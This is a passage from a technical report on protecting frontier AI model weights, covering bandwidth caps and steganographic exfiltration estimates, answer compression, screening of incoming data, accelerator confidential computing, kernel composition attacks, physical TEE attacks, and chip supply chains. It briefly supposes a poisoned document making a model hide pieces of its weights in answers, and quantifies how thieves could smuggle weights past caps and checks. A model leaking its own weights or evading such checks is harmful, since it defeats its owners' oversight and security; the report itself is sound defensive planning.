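The evidence for the middle column is decent but thin. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (its individual weights) scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before compression and 54.9 percent after compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and repair training. The original used 16 bits per parameter, so the compression was closer to 14-fold than 16-fold. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.5 bits per parameter fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, on a test where guessing scores about 25 percent. It had received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain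 more of the drop than the compression does.

The right-hand column has much weaker support. Its evidence comes from a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but Brown and colleagues didn't run full evaluations of that model. They also assume that the weights start at 16 bits each. If the 2-terabyte file already stores them at 4 bits, as some companies do when serving a model, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight makes it only 3.5 times smaller. A cautious designer should probably plan for 16-fold compression and leave some margin in case 100-fold is possible.

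On a public service, the thief also has to share the line with customers. Brown and colleagues model an attacker who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts he owns, a technique called steganography. The number of days he needs is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits sent to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the output in which he can hide data. In the paper's example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, and the attacker has 200,000 fake accounts that each receive ten pages of text per day, with data hidden in 10 percent of the output. The theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression.

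If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.999 to the power T, where T is the number of days the theft takes. Compressing the weights raises that chance from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. If each user also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. The detection rate is a guess, and the model leaves out both the greater risk of detection for a busier thief and the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines. But the result suggests that a service that returns images, and even more so one that returns video, gives the thief far more capacity to smuggle out weights than one that returns only text.

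Thiergart and colleagues say the cap should make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but they leave the specific thresholds as an open question. Even 580 days may be too short, because an OC5 operation can last several years. To keep 2 terabytes of weights safe for five years from a thief who compresses them 16-fold and uses all the allowed bandwidth undetected, the owner would have to set the cap at about 6.3 kilobits per second, or roughly 400 tokens a second at 2 bytes each. If the thief managed 100-fold compression, the same cap would protect the weights for only about ten months.

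### Compressing the answers as well

The defender can use compression too. In the scheme from Redwood Research, an inner datacenter holds the strong model, and both it and an outer datacenter hold a copy of a weaker model that the owner could accept losing. The weaker model predicts the strong model's answer token by token. The inner datacenter uses arithmetic coding to send only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outer one reconstructs the text and passes it to the user. When the weaker model predicts the next token with near certainty, sending that token takes almost no data.

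Greenblatt speculated that 100-fold compression, to about 0.1 bits per token, might be possible. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured less compression in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. On real chatbot conversations, a general model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size, and versions tuned to particular topics reduced it to 9 percent, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. They hadn't trained the weaker model to imitate the strong one, as Greenblatt had proposed doing, so better compression may be possible. When they allowed the wording to change and asked for a short rewrite, answers to competition math problems shrank to between 3 and 4 percent of their original size.

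These savings offset much of the thief's. At 1.5 bits per token, the five-year cap above would allow about 4,200 tokens a second instead of 400. But the two datacenters must calculate exactly the same predictions. A tiny numerical difference between their machines can garble everything that follows, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary inference systems aren't that exact in reproducing results.

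They also propose a much stricter arrangement, in which the strongest model never sends text. A weaker model outside the barrier drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model answers with ten bits, which the weaker model uses to revise its draft. This recovers 23 to 72 percent of the gap between a small and a large model on easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

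Most of that improvement seems to come from the small model checking its own work. When Rinberg and colleagues had the small model answer its own questions, it recovered 6.5 percent of the relevant problems on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, compared with 7.9 percent when the large model answered. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model did better without the large model. The large model was also given the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in practice. For now, ordinary compression is a much better basis for planning a facility than the ten-bit scheme.

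### Why a cap suits an agency better than the public

In 2024, Greenblatt gave his proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break physical security instead, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defense. He acknowledged having no security background. He based his case partly on an estimate that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, in which case its legitimate output would be no larger than its weights.

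Mass public services have outgrown that estimate. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post by Rinberg about the compression work, estimates that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 terabyte of text per day, about the size of a frontier model. A commenter on the post estimates 1 to 10 terabytes per datacenter per day, and a similar range for the size of the weights. These are outsiders' estimates, and they include text from weaker models. But if they are roughly right, a cap high enough to serve customers would let a thief who could use the entire line copy the model in about a day, or less with compression.

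A government agency needs far less. If each employee receives ten pages a day, or a little under 7,000 tokens, then 20,000 tokens a second would serve about 86,000 people over an eight-hour day. Even the five-year cap with compressed answers would serve about 18,000. Unlike a company with millions of outside customers, an AI company that uses the model mainly for its own research can keep most of the output inside, because the drafts and intermediate reasoning never need to cross the barrier.

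At least one commercial developer already limits outgoing traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls help the company notice and block unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its systems. It also said that introducing the limits forced it to understand how data leaves its internal systems, which improved detection. This is evidence that a working AI company can operate such limits, but it doesn't show that they would stop an OC5 operation.

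When the cap has to be high, the operator can check the model's answers for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), earlier work by Rinberg and colleagues, combines these checks with caps and a rule that no message may leave the inference server unless it answers an incoming request. The checker reruns the model on the same question and flags answers the model would not have produced. According to an online discussion of the method, *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter without getting caught?*, this cuts the data an attacker can hide to about 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, with about one false alarm in 10,000.

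A commenter there asked what the theft would cost an attacker who pays for the answers. At $25 per million tokens and about 17.6 bits per token, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 450 billion tokens and cost about $11 million. (The commenter arrived at $1.4 million by treating the terabyte as a terabit.) If the checks cut the hidden data by a factor of 200, the price rises to about $2.3 billion, more than the budget of an OC5 operation. If the attacker compresses the weights 16-fold as well, the price falls to about $140 million. An OC5 operation could afford that, but it would still have to buy trillions of tokens without attracting attention.

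### Drives and encrypted links between sites

Transfers too large for the cap, such as moving a finished model to another site, go by encrypted drive. Encryption protects the model if someone steals the drive, as long as the thief can't also get the key. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize operations on the weights, at least one of them a custodian of the weights, and suggest splitting cryptographic secrets so that neither can act alone.

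One drive can hold the entire model and bypasses the cap on the cable, so the rules for removing drives have to be as strict as that cap. A missing drive or a broken seal would reveal some failures, but if a spy copied the encrypted contents and obtained the key later, the drive would still arrive on time and intact.

For everyday traffic between the sites of the SL5 Network, Thiergart and colleagues allow network links that have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. This follows a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The second device encrypts the output of the first, so an eavesdropper who has found a flaw in one product would still have to break the other. Each encryptor must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Government users and their contractors can get higher-grade equipment certified by the NSA,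 and the draft leaves open whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough.

Using encryptors from two suppliers provides two layers of protection only if the devices fail independently. If both contain the same faulty chip, or one administrator controls both sets of keys, an attacker has little more than one layer to break. An encryptor that stops passing traffic when it fails is easy to notice, although the owner then needs an equally secure spare. A silent failure of the inner encryptor is worse, because the outer one hides it from anyone monitoring the line outside. The operator could detect some of these faults by inspecting the short cable between the two devices, where the data should already be encrypted. The encryptors keep outsiders from reading the traffic, but they don't limit its volume, and a spy at the receiving office can still read it.

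### Training across several sites

Training one model at several sites conflicts with any cap on outbound data that protects the weights. The updates that the sites exchange can be about as large as the model, so a connection fast enough to send them every few minutes could also leak the weights in about the same time.

Training methods that communicate less often don't remove this problem. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* treats DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone and synchronizes only about every 100 steps, as a way around limits on connections between accelerators. If a step takes 10 seconds and each synchronization sends 2 terabytes, synchronizing after every step would need 1.6 terabits per second. DiLoCo would cut this to 16 gigabits per second, still 16,000 times a 1 Mbit/s cap.

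Physical delivery can easily carry the volume. One 2-terabyte drive a day is equivalent to an average of 185 Mbit/s, and a courier can bring several. But with 10-second steps, each site would take 8,640 steps between daily deliveries, far more than the 100 in MIRI's example, and the copies could drift so far apart that combining them no longer helps. The draft's speculative plan for daily synchronization covers only reinforcement learning, which might tolerate the delay better because each site can spend much of its time generating and scoring its own attempts. The draft cites no experiment in which anyone trained a frontier model this way.

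Daily deliveries would also give attackers regular chances to intercept valuable drives. If each trip carried a 1-in-10,000 risk of a successful theft, the risk over a year of daily trips would be about 3.6 percent. Developers who want to avoid this risk have to fit the training run into one facility, so that facility's size and power supply limit the model they can train.

### What comes in

Barriers to data leaving the facility don't stop bad data from entering, so the draft includes a staging area where automated tools screen everything a model might read, including text, images, audio, code and configuration files. The organization sets its own thresholds, with stricter ones for riskier material such as training data and infrastructure code. It also keeps samples of detected attacks and records which version of the detector examined which data, so that it can rescan old data when the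 detector improves.

The draft is less clear about human review. Its overview says that data stays in staging until people have reviewed it, but the detailed rules ask for review only of data that the detector has flagged or couldn't process, and allow reviewers to look at a sample of that. The detailed rules are weaker but probably the only practical option. If a developer brings in 10 billion documents and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers would have 10 million documents to read, which would take roughly 90 person-years at one a minute. But under these rules, an attack that the detector misses gets in without anyone having looked at it.

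Thiergart and colleagues regard reliable detection as an unsolved research problem and require organizations to invest in it, even though the necessary breakthroughs may not come. Meanwhile, the cap limits part of the damage. If a poisoned document causes the model to hide pieces of its weights in its answers, those pieces can leave no faster than the line allows. The cap does not protect against sabotage, such as poisoned training data that makes the next model unreliable, because sabotage does not require sending data out.

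## Specifying and buying the accelerators

A cap on outgoing data slows down a thief who can already read the weights. Whether the thief can read them depends mostly on the accelerators, because the weights have to be unencrypted there while the model runs. A buyer can work out what to require in a chip by tracing how the weights get from storage into the accelerator and how the model's answers get back out.

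### From storage into the chip and back

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, contains a reference design for this path. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. A thief who copies the file can't use it without the key, though he can keep it in case he obtains the key or breaks the encryption years later. Leftover unencrypted copies are a bigger danger. If the developer trained the model outside a TEE, its servers hold an unencrypted copy until someone destroys it.

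A separate key service holds the decryption key. To get it, the program inside the TEE sends an attestation and a temporary public key. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key so that only this TEE can open it, and sends it back. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can change the rule on who receives the key and decrypt the weights without access to an accelerator. An attacker who can forge attestations can request the key directly. An attacker can also run an old, flawed version of the approved program if it is still on the list of programs entitled to the key.

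For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key generated and kept inside the TEE, without involving administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is hard with some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage. The key can be kept in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down, but a power failure would erase it. An SIDC is supposed to tolerate interruptions, so its designers would need a safe way to reload the model after each one.

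The encrypted weights next reach the host, the computer whose CPU gives the accelerator its instructions. In a single-TEE design, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, so the host passes them along without being able to read them. In a two-TEE design, a protected program on the CPU decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the accelerator and sends them on. The weights are then readable in the CPU's TEE as well, so a flaw there is enough to expose them.

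The weights stay readable in the accelerator's memory and computing cores while the model runs. An attacker might access them by opening the chip or by using debugging features that copy memory. Large models need several accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results and, during training, updates to the weights. The model's answer leaves through the host, along with anything an attacker has added to it.

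In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues require protections for most of these places:

| Place | Can someone read the weights there? | Protection in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and key service | Only someone who has obtained the key | Root of trust, protected key storage and attestation |
| Host | Yes in a two-TEE design, if the CPU's TEE fails | Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator, and encryption all the way to the chip |
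| Accelerator's memory and cores | Yes, while the model runs | Tamper protection, and signed code only |
| Links between accelerators | In part, if the traffic is unencrypted | Encryption in the link hardware |
| Return path through the host | Only if someone has mixed them into the output | Checks on how operations combine |

The manufacturer burns an identity key into each accelerator during production, and the host must have no access to the chip's key storage. At startup, the accelerator creates a signed record of the software it loads. Accelerators must also authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host.

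The accelerator must control memory isolation itself, so that even an administrator with full power over the host can't override it. It must cut off the host's access before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting the results before it restores access. This isolation is necessary even when the links between chips are encrypted, because link encryption stops someone who taps a cable but not a hostile host.

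Tamper protection must cover every part of the accelerator that handles readable data, including the cores and memory. It should detect an attempt to open the chip and might respond by erasing the data. The draft leaves the mechanism to each organization, which makes this the hardest feature to put in a contract. A buyer can test whether a chip rejects unsigned code, but "comprehensive tamper protection" is too vague to test until the buyer and supplier agree on what tools and how much time an attacker would have.

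The accelerator must also run only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed. Thiergart and colleagues call this essential because the firmware enforces all the other protections. This requirement also makes the manufacturer's signing key extremely valuable, since anyone who steals it could write firmware that every chip of that type accepts. An air gap helps because the thief would still have to get the firmware into the building.

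### Approved operations that leak in combination

An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might copy a block of memory. The host sets the order in which kernels run and where in memory each one reads its input and writes its result. A signature on a kernel proves that nobody has altered it, but the host can still misuse the kernel by running it out of order or pointing it to the wrong memory.

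Suppose the owner has approved one kernel that loads a layer of the model into working memory and another that copies a finished answer to where the host can collect it. The model needs both, and neither leaks anything in normal use. But a hostile host could point the copying kernel at the layer and collect part of the weights. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack, in which the host declares the model's address as the output address.

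The owner can't prevent this by checking each kernel alone, and there are too many combinations to check one by one. With 50 approved kernels, there are more than 300 million sequences of five, before counting the choice of memory addresses. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such composition attacks. They suggest two approaches. The firmware could accept only an approved sequence, or the owner could merge many kernels into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. Both are easier for an SIDC, which repeats the same calculation for months, than for a laboratory whose researchers change the calculation every day. The draft leaves open whether either approach would work for training and interpretability.

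### What the chip companies sell

NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU with confidential computing when the feature shipped in July 2023. According to elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post that surveyed public documentation around the beginning of 2026, NVIDIA was still the only company offering it on the accelerator itself:

| Accelerator | Protection | Main gap |
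|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | TEE and attestation on the GPU | GPU memory protected by access rules instead of encryption; no support for large-scale training |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Also encrypts traffic between GPUs | Memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted, authenticated connection to the TEE of an AMD CPU | No TEE on the GPU |
| Google TPUv7 | Root of trust and secure startup | No confidential computing on the chip |
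| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation and attestation from Amazon's surrounding Nitro system | No equivalent to NVIDIA's protection on the chip |

The companies may have added features since then, but Google's case shows that a company can want a feature and still lack it more than a year later. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's safety framework listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures at its highest security level. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs still didn't support confidential computing and that more demand might lead Google to add it to the roadmap.

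Developers increasingly use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon accelerators. If it put the same weights on all three, a thief could target the least protected. A developer can confine its most sensitive model to the best-protected chips, but then has fewer chips to run it on.

Blackwell comes closest to meeting the draft's list, with a root of trust, attestation and encrypted links. It fails on isolation, because the accelerator relies on the host's TEE, and on tamper protection, because NVIDIA leaves physical attacks out of its threat model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, whereas the draft assumes that an accelerator's memory holds readable data during computation. The paper measured speed and did not test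 security, so a buyer should ask the vendor to state in writing whether data in GPU memory stays encrypted during computation.

### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Three academic projects in 2025 showed how cheaply someone with physical access can defeat a CPU's TEE. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 of parts to break the protections of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with less than $1,000 of equipment. Both attacks worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from a team that largely overlapped with WireTap's, extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD machines with DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. It also used stolen keys to make unprotected AI workloads appear to run under NVIDIA's confidential computing.

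Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their products' threat models, which is consistent with what the industry promises. The Confidential Computing Consortium, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote it, aims only to make reading a TEE's data "not an economically or logically viable attack". An OC5 operation can afford attacks that would never be profitable for a criminal. The equipment for this attack would fit even the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's class for amateurs, although the attack would take more expertise than that class has.

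These projects attacked the CPU and its memory and did not read weights out of a GPU. But a two-TEE design sends the decryption key to any machine that presents a valid attestation, so an attestation key stolen from one genuine server might let an attacker impersonate a protected machine. The attacker could buy that server and take it apart at home. The owner can block this by recording the identity of every machine on delivery and having the key service refuse all others. An air gap also stops outside machines from contacting the key service. The attacker would then need access to a server inside the facility, so guards and escorts have to prevent the physical attacks that the vendors exclude from the chip's protections.

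### How much speed confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, on one machine with an Intel CPU and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. With real models, turning it on reduced output by between almost nothing and about 48 percent, depending mostly on the software.

Most of the loss on a single GPU comes from the host's instructions. Confidential mode encrypts the channel that carries them, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. The extra time per step is therefore roughly

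extra time = number of instructions × 12 microseconds

The serving program vLLM sent about 185 instructions per step as a 9-billion-parameter model generated tokens. The formula predicts that this would add a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds to each step, and Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. A step normally took 4.51 milliseconds, so the added delay reduced the GPU's token output by a third. Serving more users per step spreads the same delay over more work.

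The remedy is to record the series of instructions in advance and submit it as one. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, this cut the extra time added by confidential mode from 141 percent to 4 percent. Recording doesn't make the instructions secure, since a hostile host could record a harmful series. But a fixed inference service would have fewer instructions to send and check, which could make it both faster and more secure.

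Serving software can also lose time when it fetches tokens from the GPU. Normally the host fetches the latest token while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode forces the GPU to wait, which largely explains the 34 to 39 percent loss with the unmodified serving program SGLang. A patch moves the waiting to a separate process and removes almost all of the loss.

| Workload | Hardware | Slowdown |
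|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM, 8 requests at once | 1 B200 | 33% |
| The same model and program, with no instructions recorded in advance | 1 B200 | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, SGLang without overlapping steps | 1 B200 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, ten input and output lengths | 1 B200 | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token answers | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
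| The same model and answer length | 8 B200s | 2.8–3.6% |
| The same model, 256-token answers | 8 B200s | 14% |
| Training two models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 10–13% |

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows it down, and software can reduce this loss but not remove it. Encryption took 11 to 18 percent of the raw bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 10 percent for the group operations that models use, although the speeds they report for two of these imply 13 and 16 percent. The slowdown that users notice depends on how much the GPUs need to communicate. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 cut the slowdown roughly in half and kept 94 percent of the output. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange so much data.

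The main result has some independent support. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300, another Blackwell GPU, ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed in confidential mode. The paper traces the performance losses to the connection between CPU and GPU, which handles transfers one at a time. Slow transfers were also an important source of overhead on Hopper, according to earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

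Loading a model also takes longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate into a GPU of 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. At that rate, filling the 183 gigabytes of a B200 would take about 52 seconds instead of less than 4. The delay wouldn't matter in an SIDC that loads one model and keeps it for months. Researchers would mind more that confidential mode disables precise timers and profiling tools. These could leak data, but engineers use them to find out why their code is slow.

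All these figures come from a single machine. Training a frontier model also requires enormous amounts of traffic between machines, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. They expect confidential computing to make that traffic harder to handle. A loss of 2 to 4 percent is a reasonable planning figure for well-configured inference on up to eight GPUs, but the 10 to 13 percent loss for training is better treated as a minimum. The financial cost of these losses belongs in the budget for the whole facility.

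### Taking the host out of the trusted part

Dhar and colleagues, at Huawei's research center in Zurich and ETH Zurich, removed the host from the parts an owner has to trust. They changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator, and its design works as follows:

1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the accelerator, after checking that it is genuine and runs the right firmware.
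2. The owner encrypts the weights and the kernels, and the user encrypts the input. The host copies all of it to the accelerator without being able to read it.
3. When the host gives the order to start, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the input and the working data.
4. The accelerator checks that the kernels and their order match what the owner and the user approved. If anything differs, it stops.
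5. Only then does it decrypt the weights and input and run the model.
6. It encrypts the answer with the user's key before letting the host collect it, and erases the input.

The sequence check in step 4 addresses composition attacks, and the order of steps 3 and 5 provides the isolation that the SL5 draft requires. The added processing time was small for realistic inputs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 0.028 percent longer to process an input of about 2,000 tokens. GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, took 0.91 percent longer at that length and 16 percent longer with a 50-token input, because it needed so little other computation. These figures are for one request at a time, and the researchers expect slightly higher overhead with larger batches.

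Dhar and colleagues tested their prototype on single accelerators with 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model, so their results don't show how the design would perform in a frontier system with many chips joined by encrypted links. Their security analysis is informal and excludes side channels. The design also relies on the accelerator itself being secure, because encrypting everything that enters or leaves it doesn't stop someone who opens the chip while the weights are readable inside.

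An American facility is unlikely to buy Huawei chips, but the researchers think the design could also work on GPUs and TPUs. The design needed no new hardware, which suggests that another manufacturer might be able to add something similar through firmware, if its chips can block the host in the same way. The facility's owner couldn't do this alone, because the accelerator accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

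### Fixed kernels or a new chip

An owner who can't persuade a manufacturer to change anything could write a small set of fused kernels, large programs that each combine many operations, and allow nothing else to run. In the simplest case, the host could request only the next piece of an answer, and there would be no separate copying kernel to misuse. Thiergart and colleagues like this option because it doesn't depend on the vendor, but they warn that it makes the software more complex. Engineers would have to rewrite and recheck the kernels for each new kind of model.

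Fused kernels help only if the GPU refuses to run anything else, and according to the draft, Blackwell's code checks depend on the CPU's TEE. An attacker who defeats that TEE might therefore be able to load their own kernel. Honeycomb, a research system in Dhar and colleagues' comparison, checks GPU programs before they run but also relies on a CPU's TEE.

A simple new accelerator, like the inference-only device that *AI Security Priorities* proposes, could avoid both problems. With fewer functions, it would give an attacker less to combine, and it would be easier to prove that its critical parts behave as specified.

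Researchers have tried parts of this. GuardNN builds a new secure accelerator, whose security doesn't depend on the host, on a reconfigurable chip. A design for Graphcore's accelerator turns a model into one encrypted program in a clean room and sends it straight to the chip. Dhar and colleagues consider the Graphcore approach impractical for large models because it needs major hardware changes and prevents interactive work. Losing interactive work would matter little in an SIDC, where the software is fixed. The hardware changes are a bigger obstacle, since a new chip takes years to develop and a small market has to pay for it. A new chip would also start with less outside testing than one with thousands of customers.

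| Option | What the owner has to trust | Defense against composition attacks | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell with confidential computing | The GPU, the CPU's TEE and the software inside it | None built in | On sale |
| Ascend-CC's design | The accelerator and its firmware | Firmware checks the sequence | Prototype tested on single accelerators |
| Fused kernels on Blackwell | The same parts as Blackwell, plus the people who verify the kernels | Few separate operations to combine | Needs new software for each kind of model |
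| New simple accelerator | The new chip and its manufacturer | Few functions to combine | Research prototypes of parts |

For an inference facility that must open in 2028 or 2029, fused kernels on commercial GPUs look like the most realistic choice, with the building making up for the GPUs' lack of tamper protection. A research laboratory has a harder problem because its code changes too often for fused kernels to be convenient. It therefore needs isolation that doesn't depend on the host, which only the chip companies can supply.

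### Ordering years ahead

Thiergart and colleagues advise organizations to approach chip companies while engineers are still settling the architecture, because the features they want must be in the design before tapeout, when the company sends the finished design to the factory. They also recommend that contracts list each feature as a functional requirement and let the buyer test chips before accepting them.

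elsiejang1 learned at the October 2025 workshop that NVIDIA had begun researching confidential computing for GPUs six years earlier because one customer asked for it. The first product shipped in 2023, about four years after the request. At that pace, a feature requested in October 2026 would arrive around 2030, too late for the draft's target of 2028 or 2029. Changes to an existing security design could go faster, especially if firmware is enough. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators in time as an open question.

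The story also shows that a customer can influence a chip company. A company may not think a redesign is worthwhile for a single laboratory buying a few thousand secure accelerators, but it would find it hard to ignore several governments and hyperscalers asking for the same features.

Governments could also contribute technology. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government has withheld some anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release what they can, and that a government body run test sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware and measure its side channels. These steps would address the most obvious gap in commercial accelerators and give buyers and vendors a shared way to describe how much tampering a chip can withstand.

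### Checking what arrives

Even if a chip's design is genuine, someone could alter the chip at the factory, swap it during shipping or sell the buyer a counterfeit. For critical hardware, the draft calls for checks on origin and configuration, and for physical inspection before first use and periodically afterward. Inspectors can use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. To keep counterfeits out, buyers should use lists of approved bidders and manufacturers and pass the same security requirements down to their suppliers' suppliers.

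Thiergart and colleagues also want the buyer to test a sample of accelerators. Testers would try to read protected memory from the host, check that attestations are valid and try to load unsigned code. Sampling is a good way to check whether the design works as promised, because a design flaw affects every chip, but it is a poor way to find a few altered chips. If a spy has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the buyer inspects 500 at random, the sample has about a 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, chance of containing none of them. The buyer would have to inspect about 2,600 chips for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

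Even then, the inspector has to recognize the alteration. X-rays may reveal an added component or a wrong package, but a small change among more than 100 billion transistors is much harder to see. A chip could also pass every electrical test while containing a hidden function that stays inactive until it receives a signal. According to the draft, an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can bypass all its other protections, so the buyer has to consider security at the factory as well as during delivery.

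### Depending on a few factories

Buying from several chip companies provides less independence than it seems to, because TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the leading accelerators for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. An attacker with people inside the right plant might compromise several brands' chips, and an earthquake or a blockade could interrupt the supply of all of them at once. Thiergart and colleagues ask for diverse suppliers "where feasible" and for other protections where the market doesn't offer a choice, which is mostly the case for leading accelerators.

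The US Trusted Foundry program, which accredits suppliers for sensitive government chips, is one alternative. The draft suggests it for "some components". It is probably a better fit for small, critical parts, such as a separate security chip or the device that caps outgoing data, than for accelerators that need the most advanced factories. Private companies can use the program only under a government contract, so a government partner could be useful even to a company that pays for its own datacenter.

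Nevo wants the US Department of Commerce to map the supply chain down to individual components, identifying parts that come from a single source or a hostile country and shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. The government could then list trusted suppliers, invest in domestic production of the most critical parts and keep a strategic reserve. New factories take years to build, but a facility's owner can create a small reserve with its first order. Each later purchase of replacement accelerators is another chance to bring in a tampered one, so it makes sense to buy spares with the original chips, inspect them the same way and store them inside the secure area until needed.

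## Proving that critical components behave as specified

Inspecting a delivered chip can at best establish that it matches its design. If the design contains a mistake, every genuine chip has the same mistake and will still pass inspection. Engineers normally look for such mistakes by running the component on chosen inputs and checking the results. This testing works well against accidents but less well against a state that is searching for an untested input that triggers a fault. A device that reads 64-bit messages can receive more than 18 quintillion different ones. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and could still miss faults that appear only after a particular sequence of messages.

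Formal verification covers every case at once, much as a proof in algebra holds for every number without anyone trying them all. Engineers describe the component and its required behavior in mathematical language, then prove that the first implies the second. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step. The definition of formal methods in a guide from DARPA, the US military's research agency, requires "machine-checked evidence" that a system will act in intended ways and not in unintended ones (quoted in slides from the research institute SRI, 2025). For security, ruling out the unintended ways matters more. A proof can block attacks that nobody anticipated, as *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* points out, but only if the specification is right.

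### From a security goal to a manufactured part

A proof covers only the middle steps between the owner's goal and the manufactured device. For a device that caps the data leaving a Weight Enclave, the owner's goal might be to keep a foreign intelligence service from removing a usable copy of the weights for five years. Engineers turn this goal into a specification, the maximum number of bits that may leave. They then design a mechanism that enforces the maximum, describe it as a circuit, and send the circuit design to a factory.

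| Step | For the data cap | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to specification | "No usable copy leaves within five years" becomes a limit in bits | Human judgment, helped by measurements of how far weights compress |
| Specification to design | The limit becomes a counter with rules for changing it | Proof |
| Design to circuit | The rules become registers and logic gates | Proof, or software that compares the two descriptions |
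| Circuit to manufactured part | The gates become transistors on a chip | Physical inspection and electrical tests |

Nothing in the rows below corrects a mistake in the first row. If the owner assumes that a thief can compress the weights 16-fold and the thief manages 100-fold, a device that works perfectly will still enforce the wrong limit.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that any proof depends on a property, a model of the system, assumptions, simplifications, and a match between the formal description and the machine in use. The paper doesn't count these limits as weaknesses, because a reader can inspect them. That is fair, but someone has to inspect them. A buyer who reads "formally verified" in a sales brochure learns very little until she knows which property the vendor proved, for which version, and under what assumptions.

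### Removing functions before proving anything

RAND's "concept-to-circuit" engineering method for the SIDC keeps features to a minimum at every stage and uses formal methods only for the components that need the highest assurance. A builder therefore has to identify these components early.

In their slides, Comer and Young name a tool for this, the intent specification. It is Leveson's format for recording a design in levels, from the system's purpose down to its physical parts, with the reasons for each decision. Comer and Young found that working through the top three levels let them make choices that didn't depend on a particular architecture. The record should also help with proofs. An engineer who wonders why a circuit has to start in a certain state can trace the rule back to the loss it prevents. If the owner changes a requirement, the team can see which proofs to redo.

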